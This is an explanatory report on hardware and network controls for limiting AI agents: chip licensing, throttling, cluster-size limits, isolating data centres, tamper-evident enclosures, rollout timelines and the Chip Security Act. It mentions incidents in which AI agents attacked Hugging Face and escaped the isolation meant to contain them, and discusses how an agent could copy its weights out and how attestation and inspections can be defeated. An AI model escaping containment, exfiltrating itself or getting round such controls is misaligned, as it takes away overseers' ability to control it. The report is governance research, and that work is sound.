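2 × max(0, x) − 3 × max(0, y)

The first term is at most 2, and the second can only lower the result, so the output never exceeds 2. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no test could do.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of this kind for networks that help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 of these max functions, each of which either passes its input on or outputs zero. That allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so the researchers' program had to rule out huge numbers of them at once. Leading language models are vastly larger. Omohundro and Tegmark hoped that AI would extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify, but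 nobody has done this for a leading model.

Even with unlimited mathematical ability, somebody would have to write the specification. Some useful specifications are easy to state, such as that a scaffold sends no order without a chemist's signature. A proof could also show that a predictor only outputs numbers between 0 and 1, and this is trivial to prove if the last step of the calculation forces the result into that range.

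A proof about the network cannot establish that "this system will not be part of an agent", because that depends on what other people's software does with the system's answers. A specification could instead require the model to perform badly at long tasks in any scaffold, but nobody knows how to define "any scaffold" and "long tasks" mathematically, let alone prove that a model meets the requirement. Proofs therefore seem most useful for the approved software around a model, and much less useful for the model's tendency to pursue goals.

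### What exists in 2026

Ansari's April 2026 survey grades on-chip metering, embedded off-switches and flexHEG as "requires R&D", which he defines as technically plausible but without a working prototype. That seems right for systems that could enforce a rule, although parts of some designs exist.

| Design | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing through firmware | Suitable security features on the H100, according to Nvidia's documentation, and Intel's commercial licences for other processors | A published prototype on an AI chip |
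| Embedded off-switches | A design on paper that uses standard circuits | A chip that contains the blocks |
| FlexHEG | A prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail | A guarantee processor, interlock and enclosure that together enforce a rule |
| Provably compliant hardware | Programs that check proofs, and proofs about small networks | An AI chip that runs only software with a proof |

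Firmware licensing looks closest to deployment. Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a first version in about three months and a sturdier one in six, though he had no access to private details of Nvidia's chips. Two years later there is no public prototype, probably more because of weak incentives than technical difficulty. Manufacturers have little reason to restrict their own products unless a government requires it or, as Petrie suggests, lets them sell licensed chips to customers they currently can't supply.

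Petrie and colleagues reported in August 2024 that work had begun on a flexHEG demonstration unit, which would use off-the-shelf parts, cost less than $5,000 per unit, and not be intended to meet all their security requirements. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) still listed an open-source guarantee processor among the things researchers needed to develop. It also named the amount of computation used in training as the simplest claim to start with, so the first working version would probably not verify anything about agents.

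Related hardware is already in use in iPhones, where it blocks unauthorised apps, and in Google's data centres, where it checks that chips are uncompromised (Center for a New American Security (CNAS), 2024). *WADJET* (2026) reports experiments with a design for FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. The design authorises a whole job instead of licensing a quantity of work. But an FPGA is very different from a data centre full of Nvidia GPUs, and authorising jobs helps against agents only if the authority can tell which jobs run agents.

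### Could a licence forbid agents?

The licences in Petrie's firmware design do not depend on what the chip is doing. He therefore expected the firmware to be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 restrictions on cryptocurrency mining, which had to recognise a particular kind of work. The firmware would lose that simplicity if it also had to check whether the chip was running an agent.

One way to add it is to license particular software. Petrie mentions licences that permit computation only for specific model weights or approved workloads as future work. His security blocks seem poorly suited to enforcing this alone, because a block that adds two numbers receives only those numbers, and the same additions occur in every model. A flexHEG guarantee processor could do better by fingerprinting the weights and the program as they enter the enclosure and comparing the result with the licence.

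Like any list of approved software, this would miss an agent's scaffold running on a customer's laptop, because the scaffold does not have to run on the AI chip. An iPhone can block an unauthorised app because the app has to run on the phone.

The guarantee processor could in principle read the model's answers too, and block any that contained commands. But the model writes the same command for a person who asks how to delete a folder as for an agent about to delete one, so a rule strict enough to stop the agent would also stop the model from helping programmers. Enforcing the rule would require a device in every data centre to read private conversations, which is the kind of surveillance that flexHEG's designers want to avoid.

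A more practical approach is to put the condition in the law and enforce it through the licence. Petrie's application form could ask what an owner wants to use the chips for. A company might promise to run no agents above a certain risk tier, give inspectors access to its records, and accept that the authority may refuse to renew its licences if it breaks the promise. Petrie and Aarne describe a version of this in which chips receive new licences only after auditors have seen evidence that recent work followed the rules.

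Here the chip doesn't need information about whether an AI is acting as an agent. Evidence of that would come from the companies that serve models, and from auditors, employees and victims. The licence would add a penalty that is hard to ignore, because a company can delay paying a fine but can't run a chip that has stopped.

However, the penalty would often come too late. OpenAI discovered only a week after the attack on Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible, so a refusal based on that discovery would have come a week late even with daily licences. Shorter licences limit how long a violation can continue once somebody has reported it, but they don't speed up the report.

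Refusing to renew licences would also be a blunt penalty. A cloud company might have 10,000 chips serving hospitals, schools and one customer running a forbidden agent. If the authority refused to renew any of the licences, it would punish every customer, and the company would know that the authority was reluctant to do so. Milder steps, such as shorter licences or fewer licensed chips, would be more believable threats. The cloud company could also close the customer's account, which requires no special hardware. Licences add most where the chips' owner is breaking the rule, or where somebody has stolen or smuggled the chips.

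A government could also issue licences that don't restrict agency, and refuse to renew them only in an emergency. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was voluntary. With licences, a government could force a pause on an unwilling company, provided it knew which chips the company was using. But OpenAI could leave its models running without tools, whereas a chip without a licence couldn't be used even to answer questions.

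## Slowing chips down and limiting how they connect

A government that suspected a model of misbehaving might prefer to slow its chips rather than shut them off, so that the model could keep answering questions during an investigation. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a Princeton University study from July, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) describe circuits that could slow a chip while it is running. They tested the idea only in simulation. Other proposals leave chips at full speed but restrict which other chips or outside computers they can exchange data with.

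### Slowing instead of stopping

A full shutdown also stops any other work on the same chips, but Ma and colleagues object to it mainly because it suits only threats that are certain and severe. Developers can't reliably tell what a model intends, so an operator will rarely be sure enough to shut down a busy service. With a graded control, the operator could cut a quarter of a chip's speed on weak evidence and most of it on strong evidence.

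The design depends on a difference between the two phases of inference. When a model reads a prompt, the chip processes many tokens at once and does a lot of arithmetic on data it has already loaded. When the model writes its answer, it produces one token at a time, and the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. A control that slows one phase may therefore hardly affect the other.

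Ma and colleagues simulated an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, and ran the main calculations of three openly available language models on it. They tested ten controls and chose four. Each control either cut a resource in steps to one-eighth of its normal level or lengthened a delay up to eightfold. Three of the chosen controls act on the L2 cache, a fast memory that the whole chip shares. The fourth acts on what engineers call shared memory, a smaller memory inside each core.

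| Control | Speed lost when reading | Speed lost when writing | Added flip-flops | Time to settle, in clock cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 |
| Longer wait for the L2 cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | No comparable figure |
| Fewer replies from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000 to 7,000 |
| Fewer simultaneous uses of shared memory | 63% | 17% | None | About 5,000 |

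A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit, and about 10,000 of them is a negligible addition to a chip with tens of billions of transistors. The controls also work quickly. At the A100's clock speed, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently a slip in the units.)

Lowering the chip's clock speeds would work too, but Ma and colleagues left that out of their final four controls because it slows every kind of program. Those controls had much less effect on six other programs, including scientific and graphics software, except for a scientific simulation that also relies on shared memory. Switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything.

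This selectivity separates language models from other software, but it doesn't separate agents from chatbots. Caching comes closest to doing so, because it leaves an agent doing mostly writing, so the longer wait for the L2 cache would affect it most. That control becomes less effective on a busy server. When more than roughly 500 to 1,000 requests are handled together, writing begins to use the chip the way reading does, and the operator would have to switch to the other controls.

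The 80 per cent figure may also be too high for long-running agents. The longer wait has much less effect on the part of the calculation that uses earlier text, and that part grows as the text gets longer. The simulated requests had at most 4,096 tokens of history, which is short for a coding agent.

Ma and colleagues leave open how anyone would detect misbehaviour. They mention a classifier on the chip that would judge the model's behaviour, but this would need advances in understanding what goes on inside models. The alternative is a signed signal from a trusted authority, which would have to detect the misbehaviour some other way.

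### What five times as long is worth

If a chip loses 80 per cent of its speed, a one-hour task takes five hours, provided the model's calculations fill the whole hour. If an agent spends half the hour running commands and tests on ordinary processors, only the other half slows down, and the task takes three hours.

A system running on slower chips is just as autonomous. It pursues the same goal and makes the same decisions without asking anyone. Aguirre compared people supervising AGI to a chief executive whose staff works at a hundred times his speed. A fivefold slowdown would still leave the staff working at twenty times his speed.

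Slowing a model down is little help to people trying to check a single action. A model that normally writes 50 tokens a second takes 0.4 seconds to write a 20-token command. After the slowdown it would take two seconds, and nobody can judge a command in the extra 1.6 seconds. If the command goes to another computer, that computer still runs it at full speed, so deleting a database takes no longer than before.

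Slowing helps more against a long series of actions. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. If an alarm had gone off after the first day and OpenAI had slowed the agents' chips to a fifth of their normal speed, the remaining two days of work would have taken ten, assuming the agents' speed depended only on the model's calculations. OpenAI could also have stopped the agents completely, so slowing is useful mainly when the alarm might be false and a shutdown would hurt many innocent users.

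Slowing the chips before any alarm is less useful than it sounds, because the agents would also take five times as long to do whatever set off the alarm, so the warning would come later. The extra time also doesn't help if the overseer isn't watching, and OpenAI took a week to notice in July.

Ma and colleagues point out that an operator, or the AI itself, could restore the speed by switching to a smaller model. They regard this as a success because the smaller model is less capable. For long tasks, the lost capability might matter more than the delay, since a model that makes more mistakes per step is much less likely to finish.

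### Groups of chips that cannot grow

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that exchange data at very high speed, so a regulator could try to limit that exchange. RAND's 2024 report discusses manufacturing chips in a "fixed set" that have fast connections only to one another. *Keep the Future Human* proposes that each chip carry a list of the other chips it may connect to, and that the hardware refuse all others. Aguirre also mentions a stricter version in which every pair of chips needs the licensing authority's permission to connect.

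O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the traffic between chips, which could let the hardware limit how many chips work together. The H100 already counts its NVLink traffic to other GPUs, and Ansari notes that extra circuits could cap that traffic at a level set by a licence.

Chips with short lists of permitted connections could still form a large cluster. Training programs often combine their results around a ring, in which each chip passes data to the next. Each chip in a ring of 100,000 would need only two neighbours on its list. To limit cluster size, the authority would have to make the lists match, so that every chip in a group could connect to all the other members and to no other chips. It could then choose any group size. Groups of 100,000 H100s would correspond to Aguirre's speed cap.

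In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) work out an example with much smaller groups, using network equipment that data centres could add to existing chips. They divide the chips into pods of 128 H100s. Data moves at full speed inside a pod, but at only 1 megabit a second in each direction between the pod and everything else. A single pod computing at full speed would need about 250 years to reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. It could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, so a treaty with that lower limit would need smaller pods.

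The 1-megabit limit comes from comparing what training and inference need to send. Scher and Thiergart use figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights:

- In ordinary training, each pod sends out a correction for every weight every 6.2 seconds. That is about 810 gigabytes each time, or 131 gigabytes a second.
- In inference, a pod might read 40,000 tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes a second.

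Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much data. A limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second leaves enough bandwidth for the text but makes ordinary training too slow to be practical.

It would also take 75 days to load the model onto the chips, so Scher and Thiergart would allow a fast connection for a short time, perhaps once every 48 hours. A developer could use these connections to exchange training results. But each pod would have done nearly 28,000 training steps since the last exchange, and the experiments the paper cites had at most 500 steps between exchanges.

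Inspectors could check the switches with cameras and surprise visits, without seeing anyone's code or data. They might also enclose each pod in a metal cage to block hidden radio links. Scher and Thiergart think all this could be ready in less than two years. However, the connection might not have enough bandwidth for images and video.

Agents' commands would easily fit within the bandwidth limit because they are text. If each of the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident had written 50 tokens a second continuously, their combined output would have been about 128 kilobytes a second, roughly what the limit allows a single pod.

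Much smaller pods could restrict which models a data centre runs. Llama 3.1 405B does not fit on eight H100s at 16 bits per weight, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that pods of four could rule out large models. This would weaken agents, but it would also weaken chatbots and a large predictor like Scientist AI.

### Training over a slow connection

Newer training methods let each group of chips work separately for many steps and then exchange compressed results. Scher and Thiergart assume these methods could make the exchanges a hundred times less frequent and a hundred times smaller. Training would then need a bandwidth of about 13 megabytes (105 megabits) a second, and their limit would still slow training about a hundredfold.

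*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer with ordinary 100-megabit internet connections and no site larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s. The hardware would cost $1.6 million for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, about $31 million for 10²⁵, and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶, which would also take more than 4,700 sites. The 10²⁶ run would produce a model only as good as one from a well-designed run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one place, partly because small sites lack the memory for a model of the right size.

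A limit near the speed of home broadband would therefore not stop fairly large runs, although it would make the largest ones very wasteful. It is harder to say whether 1 megabit would be low enough. In Rahman's formula, the efficiency loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps between exchanges. For a model with 250 billion weights, exchanging every 1,900 steps instead of every 19 would cut the traffic a hundredfold and lower this part of the efficiency from about 94 to 84 per cent. Nobody has shown that the formula holds that far, and other losses might also grow.

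Scher and Thiergart doubt that better methods will close the gap between what training and text generation require, but accept that regulators may have to change the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues are more pessimistic and expect only modest benefits in the near term. Their dispute is about training, however, and a developer with a finished model needs only one pod to run agents.

### Closing a data centre's outside links

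An agent that sends an email, buys something or breaks into a server has to send data out of the data centre. Limiting outside connections therefore restricts these actions more directly than slowing the chips does. The limit can apply to how much data leaves or where it goes.

Restricting the amount of data sent out mainly protects the model's weights. Scher and Thiergart mention a proposal by Greenblatt to make uploads so slow that copying a model out would take too long. This would matter if an agent tried to copy itself to a computer outside anyone's control. But a large data centre has to send out a lot of text. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a pod writing answers sends up to 17 kilobytes a second, so 100 pods would send up to 1.7 megabytes a second. At that rate, a thief could copy out Llama 3.1 405B in five and a half days, or in about eight hours if the model were compressed to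 one bit per weight, which they think is probably feasible. The theft would use the whole connection, so the operator should notice, but would not have long to stop it.

No such limit would stop a command, which is only a few dozen bytes long. To prevent actions, the data centre would have to restrict where messages can go. The strictest version has no outside connection, so people use the system from terminals in the building and carry the results out. A milder version allows connections to a short list of approved addresses.

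Even with read-only access to the web, a model sends out a message with every request, and some websites do things in response. When the OpenAI agent consulted an outside chatbot in September, it was in a sense only looking something up. A safer compromise would be to copy useful websites into the data centre every night. The model could search the copy without sending anything out, though its information would be up to a day old.

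Ma and colleagues describe the dilemma that an agent needs broad access to be useful but could misuse that access. How much usefulness a closed system loses depends on the work. It could still explain a disease, translate a contract, or write a program and test it on a copy of the customer's software. A scientist about to start a three-week experiment loses little by carrying the system's suggestion to the laboratory. A company loses much more if it wants AI to answer its email, repair a website at night or react to changing prices. It would also lose the connections between the model and its other software, through which many businesses now use AI.

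A commercial service has to accept outside connections from its customers, so a scaffold on a customer's laptop could still carry out the model's answers. Preventing this would mean blocking ordinary software from using the service.

The restriction works much better where the developer also controls everyone who receives the answers, such as when it trains or tests an unreleased model. The attack on Hugging Face and the September incident both began in such a setting, and in both cases the agents got around the isolation that was meant to contain them. A building with no cable to the internet would have been much harder to get out of than one that relied on software to refuse certain connections. The agents could still have attacked other machines inside the building, so the developer would also need to separate the tests from its own systems.

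These controls use cables, switches and other ordinary network equipment, so they don't need a special AI chip. An inspector can check them without knowing whether the model running on the hardware is an agent.

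## Tampering, existing chips and the time needed

Data centres can already unplug cables, but most of the proposed controls inside AI chips still have to be built. Ansari's April 2026 survey estimates how close twenty controls are to use. He collected proposals from policy papers published since 2022, merged those that overlapped, and compared the resulting controls with engineering research on chip security. Seven of the controls monitor chips, six verify owners' claims, and seven enforce rules.

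### Four grades of readiness

Ansari adapted his grades from technology readiness levels, a scale that runs from 1 for a bare idea to 9 for a proven product. Where his sources disagreed, he chose the lower grade. The table shows the controls that matter most for a limit on agents. Some appear in two forms, because a version for cooperative owners is often much closer to a finished product than one that works even when owners are hostile.

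| Grade | Level | Meaning | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | A working prototype or product exists | Recognising training in a cooperative data centre, coarse power monitoring, inspections, refusal of service by cloud companies, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no basic research | Recognising disguised training, locating chips by signal delay, commercial attestation, limits on cluster size through network equipment |
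| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, attestation that resists a state, operating licences, off-switches, flexHEG |
| Speculative | 1 | An idea with no clear route to a product | Connection limits inside the chip, training that starts only when several governments approve |

His main finding is that the controls a treaty would need most are the least mature. He puts six controls at the core of a treaty. Two of these, inspections and controls on chipmaking supplies, are usable now or soon. The other four have no working prototype: on-chip metering, off-switches, flexHEG and proof of training. In proof of training, a developer saves copies of the weights during a run so that inspectors can repeat parts of it. A country that regulates only its own companies is much better placed, because it can use the records that cloud companies already keep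 and require those companies to check their customers' identities.

A chip that runs only approved tools would need both strong attestation and a licence enforced in hardware, so it is at least as far off as they are. The controls available today mostly work without special chips, through the companies that run data centres.

Ansari assigned the grades himself from published work, so secret projects may be further along than he thinks. Some grades also look dated. He wrote that nobody had systematically tested classifiers on disguised training or measured how often power monitoring raises false alarms, but the 2026 studies by Rahman and Tajdari and by Kimpson and colleagues have since done both. His grade for commercial attestation may be too generous, since it has turned out to be cheap to defeat.

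### What different attackers could defeat

In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to break the attestation of fully updated servers. They could run work outside the protected environment and still pass Nvidia's check that it was running inside. Intel (2025) replied that its protections are not meant to cover physical attacks of this kind.

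Intel's position is reasonable for its usual customers. A bank that rents a server mainly fears hackers and other tenants, and it relies on the cloud company to guard the building. But a regulator suspects the owner, who can open the machine at any time. Attestation on today's hardware is therefore weak evidence about an owner who wants to cheat, unless somebody else is watching the machines.

Ansari divides possible attackers into three classes:

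| Attacker | What it could be expected to defeat | What Ansari thinks would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| A commercial firm avoiding fees or reports | Weak firmware checks, licence software with flaws, and classifiers | Signed firmware and proper checks at start-up |
| A well-funded group in a country with lax rules | The physical protection of selected chips | Protection that costs more to defeat than the rules cost to follow |
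| A state | Nearly any protection on individual chips, and possibly the manufacturing process | Traces that inspectors can find afterwards |

The $1,000 result suggests he underestimates the first class, since almost any firm could afford it. The risk of getting caught may deter firms more than the cost. Petrie and Aarne expect a company to involve only a few trusted employees, because anyone involved might talk. But their example, Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, involved dozens.

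A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protections on a single chip, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to repeat the work on thousands. He worries more that a state might insert a weakness during design or manufacture, because the weakness would then be in every chip of that type. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the defences against this, finds that no single technique is sufficient, and recommends using several at once.

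Ansari also doubts one of the cheaper designs, Petrie's off-switch blocks. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, which Ansari thinks may be too few once designers add the protections that payment cards and terminals need against similar attacks. FlexHEG can concentrate its defences in one enclosure, but then one successful attack on the enclosure may be enough to defeat them.

### Seals and inspections

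The designers aim to make cheaters lose more than they gain, though they don't expect to make chips tamper-proof against a state. The protection needed depends on whether the cheater wants to stay hidden.

A tamper-evident enclosure shows traces of interference, such as a broken seal. This deters a government that wants to appear to keep a treaty, but not one that openly leaves it. To stop a government that openly leaves, the enclosure must also disable the chip when it detects tampering, before anyone can remove the controls. Petrie and Aarne report that only four devices held the top rating under the American standard for protected cryptographic hardware in April 2025. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think states probably could. An enclosure for AI chips would also have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip.

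Ansari models the tamper-evident approach on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA compares declared stocks with what its inspectors find, and uses cameras and environmental samples to look for anything undeclared. It cannot shut down a reactor remotely, and relies on finding violations and on other countries reacting to them. Inspectors of AI chips could similarly compare a register of chips with the contents of data centres and look for broken seals.

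Random checks work well if many chips have been altered. If a fraction f of the chips shows tampering, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen chips does is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If an owner of a million H100s altered 10,000 of them for a secret training run, those chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months at full speed. An inspector who examined 300 of the million chips would have a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered one, provided tampering always left a visible trace.

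The same method is poor at catching agents. If each agent needed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about 120 H100s at full speed could run a group like the one that attacked Hugging Face. If the owner had altered only those chips, an inspector who checked 300 would have about a 3.5 per cent chance of finding one, and would have to check about 25,000 to have a 95 per cent chance. The owner might not need to alter any chips if the scaffold ran on another computer.

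Repairs make seals less reliable as evidence of tampering, because technicians have a legitimate reason to break a seal when they replace a broken chip, and a cheat could use the same excuse. Such repairs could be frequent. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used 16,000 H100s and stopped 466 times in 54 days. Faulty hardware caused 78 per cent of the unexpected stops. A data centre could seal spare chips inside each enclosure so that it needed opening less often, or have cameras record every repair.

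The nuclear comparison is also imperfect because, unlike chips, uranium gives off radiation that border detectors can pick up. The nuclear inspection system took decades to build and still has gaps. Petrie and Aarne also cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty that made cheating less attractive without perfect verification, but it is a poor precedent because it has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while belonging to it.

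### The chips already sold

A requirement that applied only to new chips would not cover the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that about 16 million were in operation by then, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million. Controls on only those three companies would therefore miss most of the world's AI computing power.

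Old chips lose importance quickly. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, published in January 2026, the H100 already brought in less than 10 per cent of Nvidia's AI revenue, and the newer B300 brought in most of it. If the world's total computing power grows by a factor g each year, today's chips will make up a tenth of it after

t = ln 10 / ln g

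*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives 3.3 for g, so this would take 1.9 years. Petrie and Aarne use a growth rate of 2.3 for Nvidia's chips alone, which gives 2.8 years. They are unsure whether such growth can continue past 2030, when the chips would start to use a significant share of electricity production. If growth slowed, the old chips would remain important for longer.

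Fast growth also means that delay adds many more unprotected chips, because manufacturers can keep making them until a requirement takes effect. If total computing capacity kept growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, the world would have about 66 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, nearly all without the new controls.

A tenth of the world's computing power may be too little to train the largest models, but it is plenty for running agents. One per cent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 could run up to two million agents on a model with a trillion active parameters. Waiting for old chips to become obsolete therefore works much better for a cap on training than for a limit on agents.

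A government's fastest option for existing chips is a firmware update, which could add licences, location checks or better reports within months. But the manufacturer has to sign the update, and it doesn't make the chip harder to tamper with physically. The owner also has to install it, and an owner who refuses keeps a chip that works as before. Once a licence requirement is installed, it can force later updates, because the chip stops working without a new licence.

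Updates would therefore reach cooperative owners first. They could still cover much of the total computing power, since five American companies own 71 per cent of it by Epoch AI's count, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The rest, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, belongs to other owners, including any who bought smuggled chips.

The government could also fit enclosures around existing servers. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an early 2026 article in the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, reports that a start-up called Tamper Sec is developing physical protection for this purpose. Replacing the chips in the major data centres would be more secure, but the article estimates this would take three to five years. Scrapping every old chip would give the strongest guarantee, but at an enormous cost.

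### Models that fit on a laptop

None of these options covers ordinary computers. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes controls mainly for data-centre chips, with at most limited controls on consumer graphics cards if export rules are extended to them.

A model with 10 billion weights takes up about 10 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so it fits on many laptops. If the laptop reads 100 gigabytes of memory a second, the model can write about ten tokens a second, or nearly 300,000 in eight hours. That is slow for a chatbot but may be enough for an agent that can work unattended. Such a model is much less capable than the leading ones, but Puri argues, in a paper Ansari cites, that models far below the usual compute thresholds can pose significant risks. Puri also argues that lowering the thresholds to catch them would disrupt a lot of harmless research and business.

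Some indirect evidence suggests that running models on personal computers is becoming more common. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 998 citations of Apple's hardware in open AI research, up from 741 a year earlier, and attributes the rise to local use of models and developers' everyday work. But citations in papers are a poor measure of what the public runs at home.

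Chip controls would also come too late for models that people have already downloaded. A limit on agents that run on ordinary computers would have to rely on the websites, banks and other services the agents use, or on penalties for the people who run them.

### How long new hardware would take

The most quoted estimate is from CNAS, which said in January 2024 that the technical work would take 18 months if leading chip companies were closely involved, and could take up to four years. Ansari, also drawing on CNAS's work, adds four years for the new chips to become sufficiently widespread. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change all the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in advanced AI development. Aarne also worked on the CNAS estimate, so the two are not independent.

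The table shows when each plan would be complete if serious work began in October 2026.

| Plan | Development | Spread | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as Ansari reports it | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | Spring 2032 to autumn 2034 |
| Petrie and Aarne, flexHEG built into chips | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | Mid-2030 to autumn 2034 |
| Petrie and Aarne, flexHEG added to existing hardware | 2–4 years in total | Included | Late 2028 to late 2030 |
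| Forecasting AI Futures, tamper-evident retrofits | 3–8 years in total | Included | Late 2029 to late 2034 |
| Forecasting AI Futures, tamper-proof chips | 3–7 years | 3–5 years | Late 2032 to late 2038 |

The shortest estimate assumes that flexHEG fits easily into existing servers, which Petrie and Aarne consider their main uncertainty. The estimates for tamper-proof chips also conflict. CNAS's summary includes tamper-proofing in its range of 18 months to four years, while Forecasting AI Futures takes four to eight years from the same report and subtracts one year for progress since then. The longer range seems more believable for protection against a state, since even the best existing enclosures probably don't provide it.

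Little of this work has started. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. They outlined a programme costing between $10 million and $100 million, and their estimates for its parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years of work. Forecasting AI Futures reports that flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024, partly from Aguirre's Future of Life Institute, but that no projects were active by early 2026. It attributes this to high costs and the lack of revenue. The 2027 target now looks unrealistic for anything beyond a demonstration.

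AI is advancing much faster than this. METR's time horizon roughly quadrupled in the six months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, though the later figure is very uncertain. A six-year chip project has to be designed for AI systems that nobody has seen yet. This is a good argument for rules that authorised parties can update, as in flexHEG, rather than fixing one definition of an agent in the circuits.

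The computation needed to train a model of a given capability also falls while the project is under way. If it keeps falling threefold a year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 2.4 × 10²² in five and a half years and 1.5 × 10²¹ in eight. An undeclared group of 16 old H100s could train the first in two and a half weeks and the second in about a day. The trend may not last that long. If it does, the controls could arrive too late to limit today's level of capability but still be useful for the most advanced models of that time.

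### How long chip production stays concentrated

The plan also needs a few manufacturers to cooperate. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories made chips with features below 14 nanometres, and three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, made the most advanced logic chips. A few allied governments could therefore require new functions in almost every leading AI chip. Ansari describes scenarios in which these governments lose this influence by about 2032 or about 2036, as other countries build factories and training spreads over distant sites. Most of the ranges in the table above end after 2032, so work that started in 2026 would have little room for delay.

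China is the main reason to expect the influence to shrink. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Huawei's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 132,000 H100-equivalents, about 3 per cent of the listed companies' total, and Nvidia's at 2.96 million. Epoch AI now also tracks Cambricon, a second Chinese designer. Ansari's sources disagree about how far behind China is. According to one, it is generations behind in the machines that print the finest circuits, while according to another, its chips are approaching the performance of recent Western designs.

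A small market share can still be enough to escape the controls. Huawei's chips from a single quarter have the computing power of 132,000 H100s, more than the 100,000 that Aguirre's speed cap allows. If they all trained one model at 40 per cent of full speed, they would reach his training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in about seven months. Many customers share these chips, and using so many together is difficult. But China would not need to match Nvidia's output to train a very large model on chips without foreign controls, and it would need far fewer chips to run agents.

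Requiring controls could speed up the loss of influence. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export rules push a rival country to develop its own technology sooner. An off-switch controlled by a foreign government could have a similar effect, since it would give buyers a reason to choose a less advanced chip without one.

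## Chip laws, an international agreement and who holds the keys

American exporters may soon have to prove that their AI chips have not ended up in China. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling. The bill deals with where chips are and who has them, and does not limit what people run on them, including agents.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

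In June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered the measure as an addition to the annual defence bill. His text would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The department could choose among several kinds:

- periodic audits or stocktakes at the buyer's site;
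- statements from a company the department trusts that it can account for every chip under its control;
- replies to a trusted server, whose timing limits how far away a chip can be;
- any other method that gives the department enough confidence.

The choice could differ by region and company, so a chip might satisfy the law without any new function, as long as an auditor visits and counts it.

The text also states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area), or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found similar caution in an earlier draft, which left two measures for later study, slowing chips down and collecting data on their use.

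The June text does not cover chips inside the United States, so a company in Ohio would not have to report where its chips were. It also does not cover ordinary processors, which usually run an agent's scaffold. A company in Singapore could run a million agents on its chips and still comply fully, provided the chips stayed in Singapore.

The bill's deadlines have grown longer since 2025. According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows a year for basic mechanisms, up from 180 days in the first version. It also gives the department two years to study better mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic rules would be due by December 2027, and the better ones might not arrive until the end of 2030.

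The reporting duty has weakened too. Under the committee's text, the department's final rule had to make companies report when they could not confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place. Under Huizenga's June text, the rule "may include" such a duty. The department could also waive any requirement it judged an undue burden on American competitiveness, if foreign chips outside the law were plentiful enough and its other powers had not solved the problem.

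Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand, so at least some inspections should be random. She would also require the department to record each exported chip's location and user, which the bill only allows, because a later treaty could use the records. These records seem especially important, since inspectors can't tell that a chip is missing unless they know it should be there.

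The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need only the equivalent of ten more full-time employees to carry out the bill, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Ten people could write rules and process licences, but not inspect the world's data centres.

### How close the bill is to becoming law

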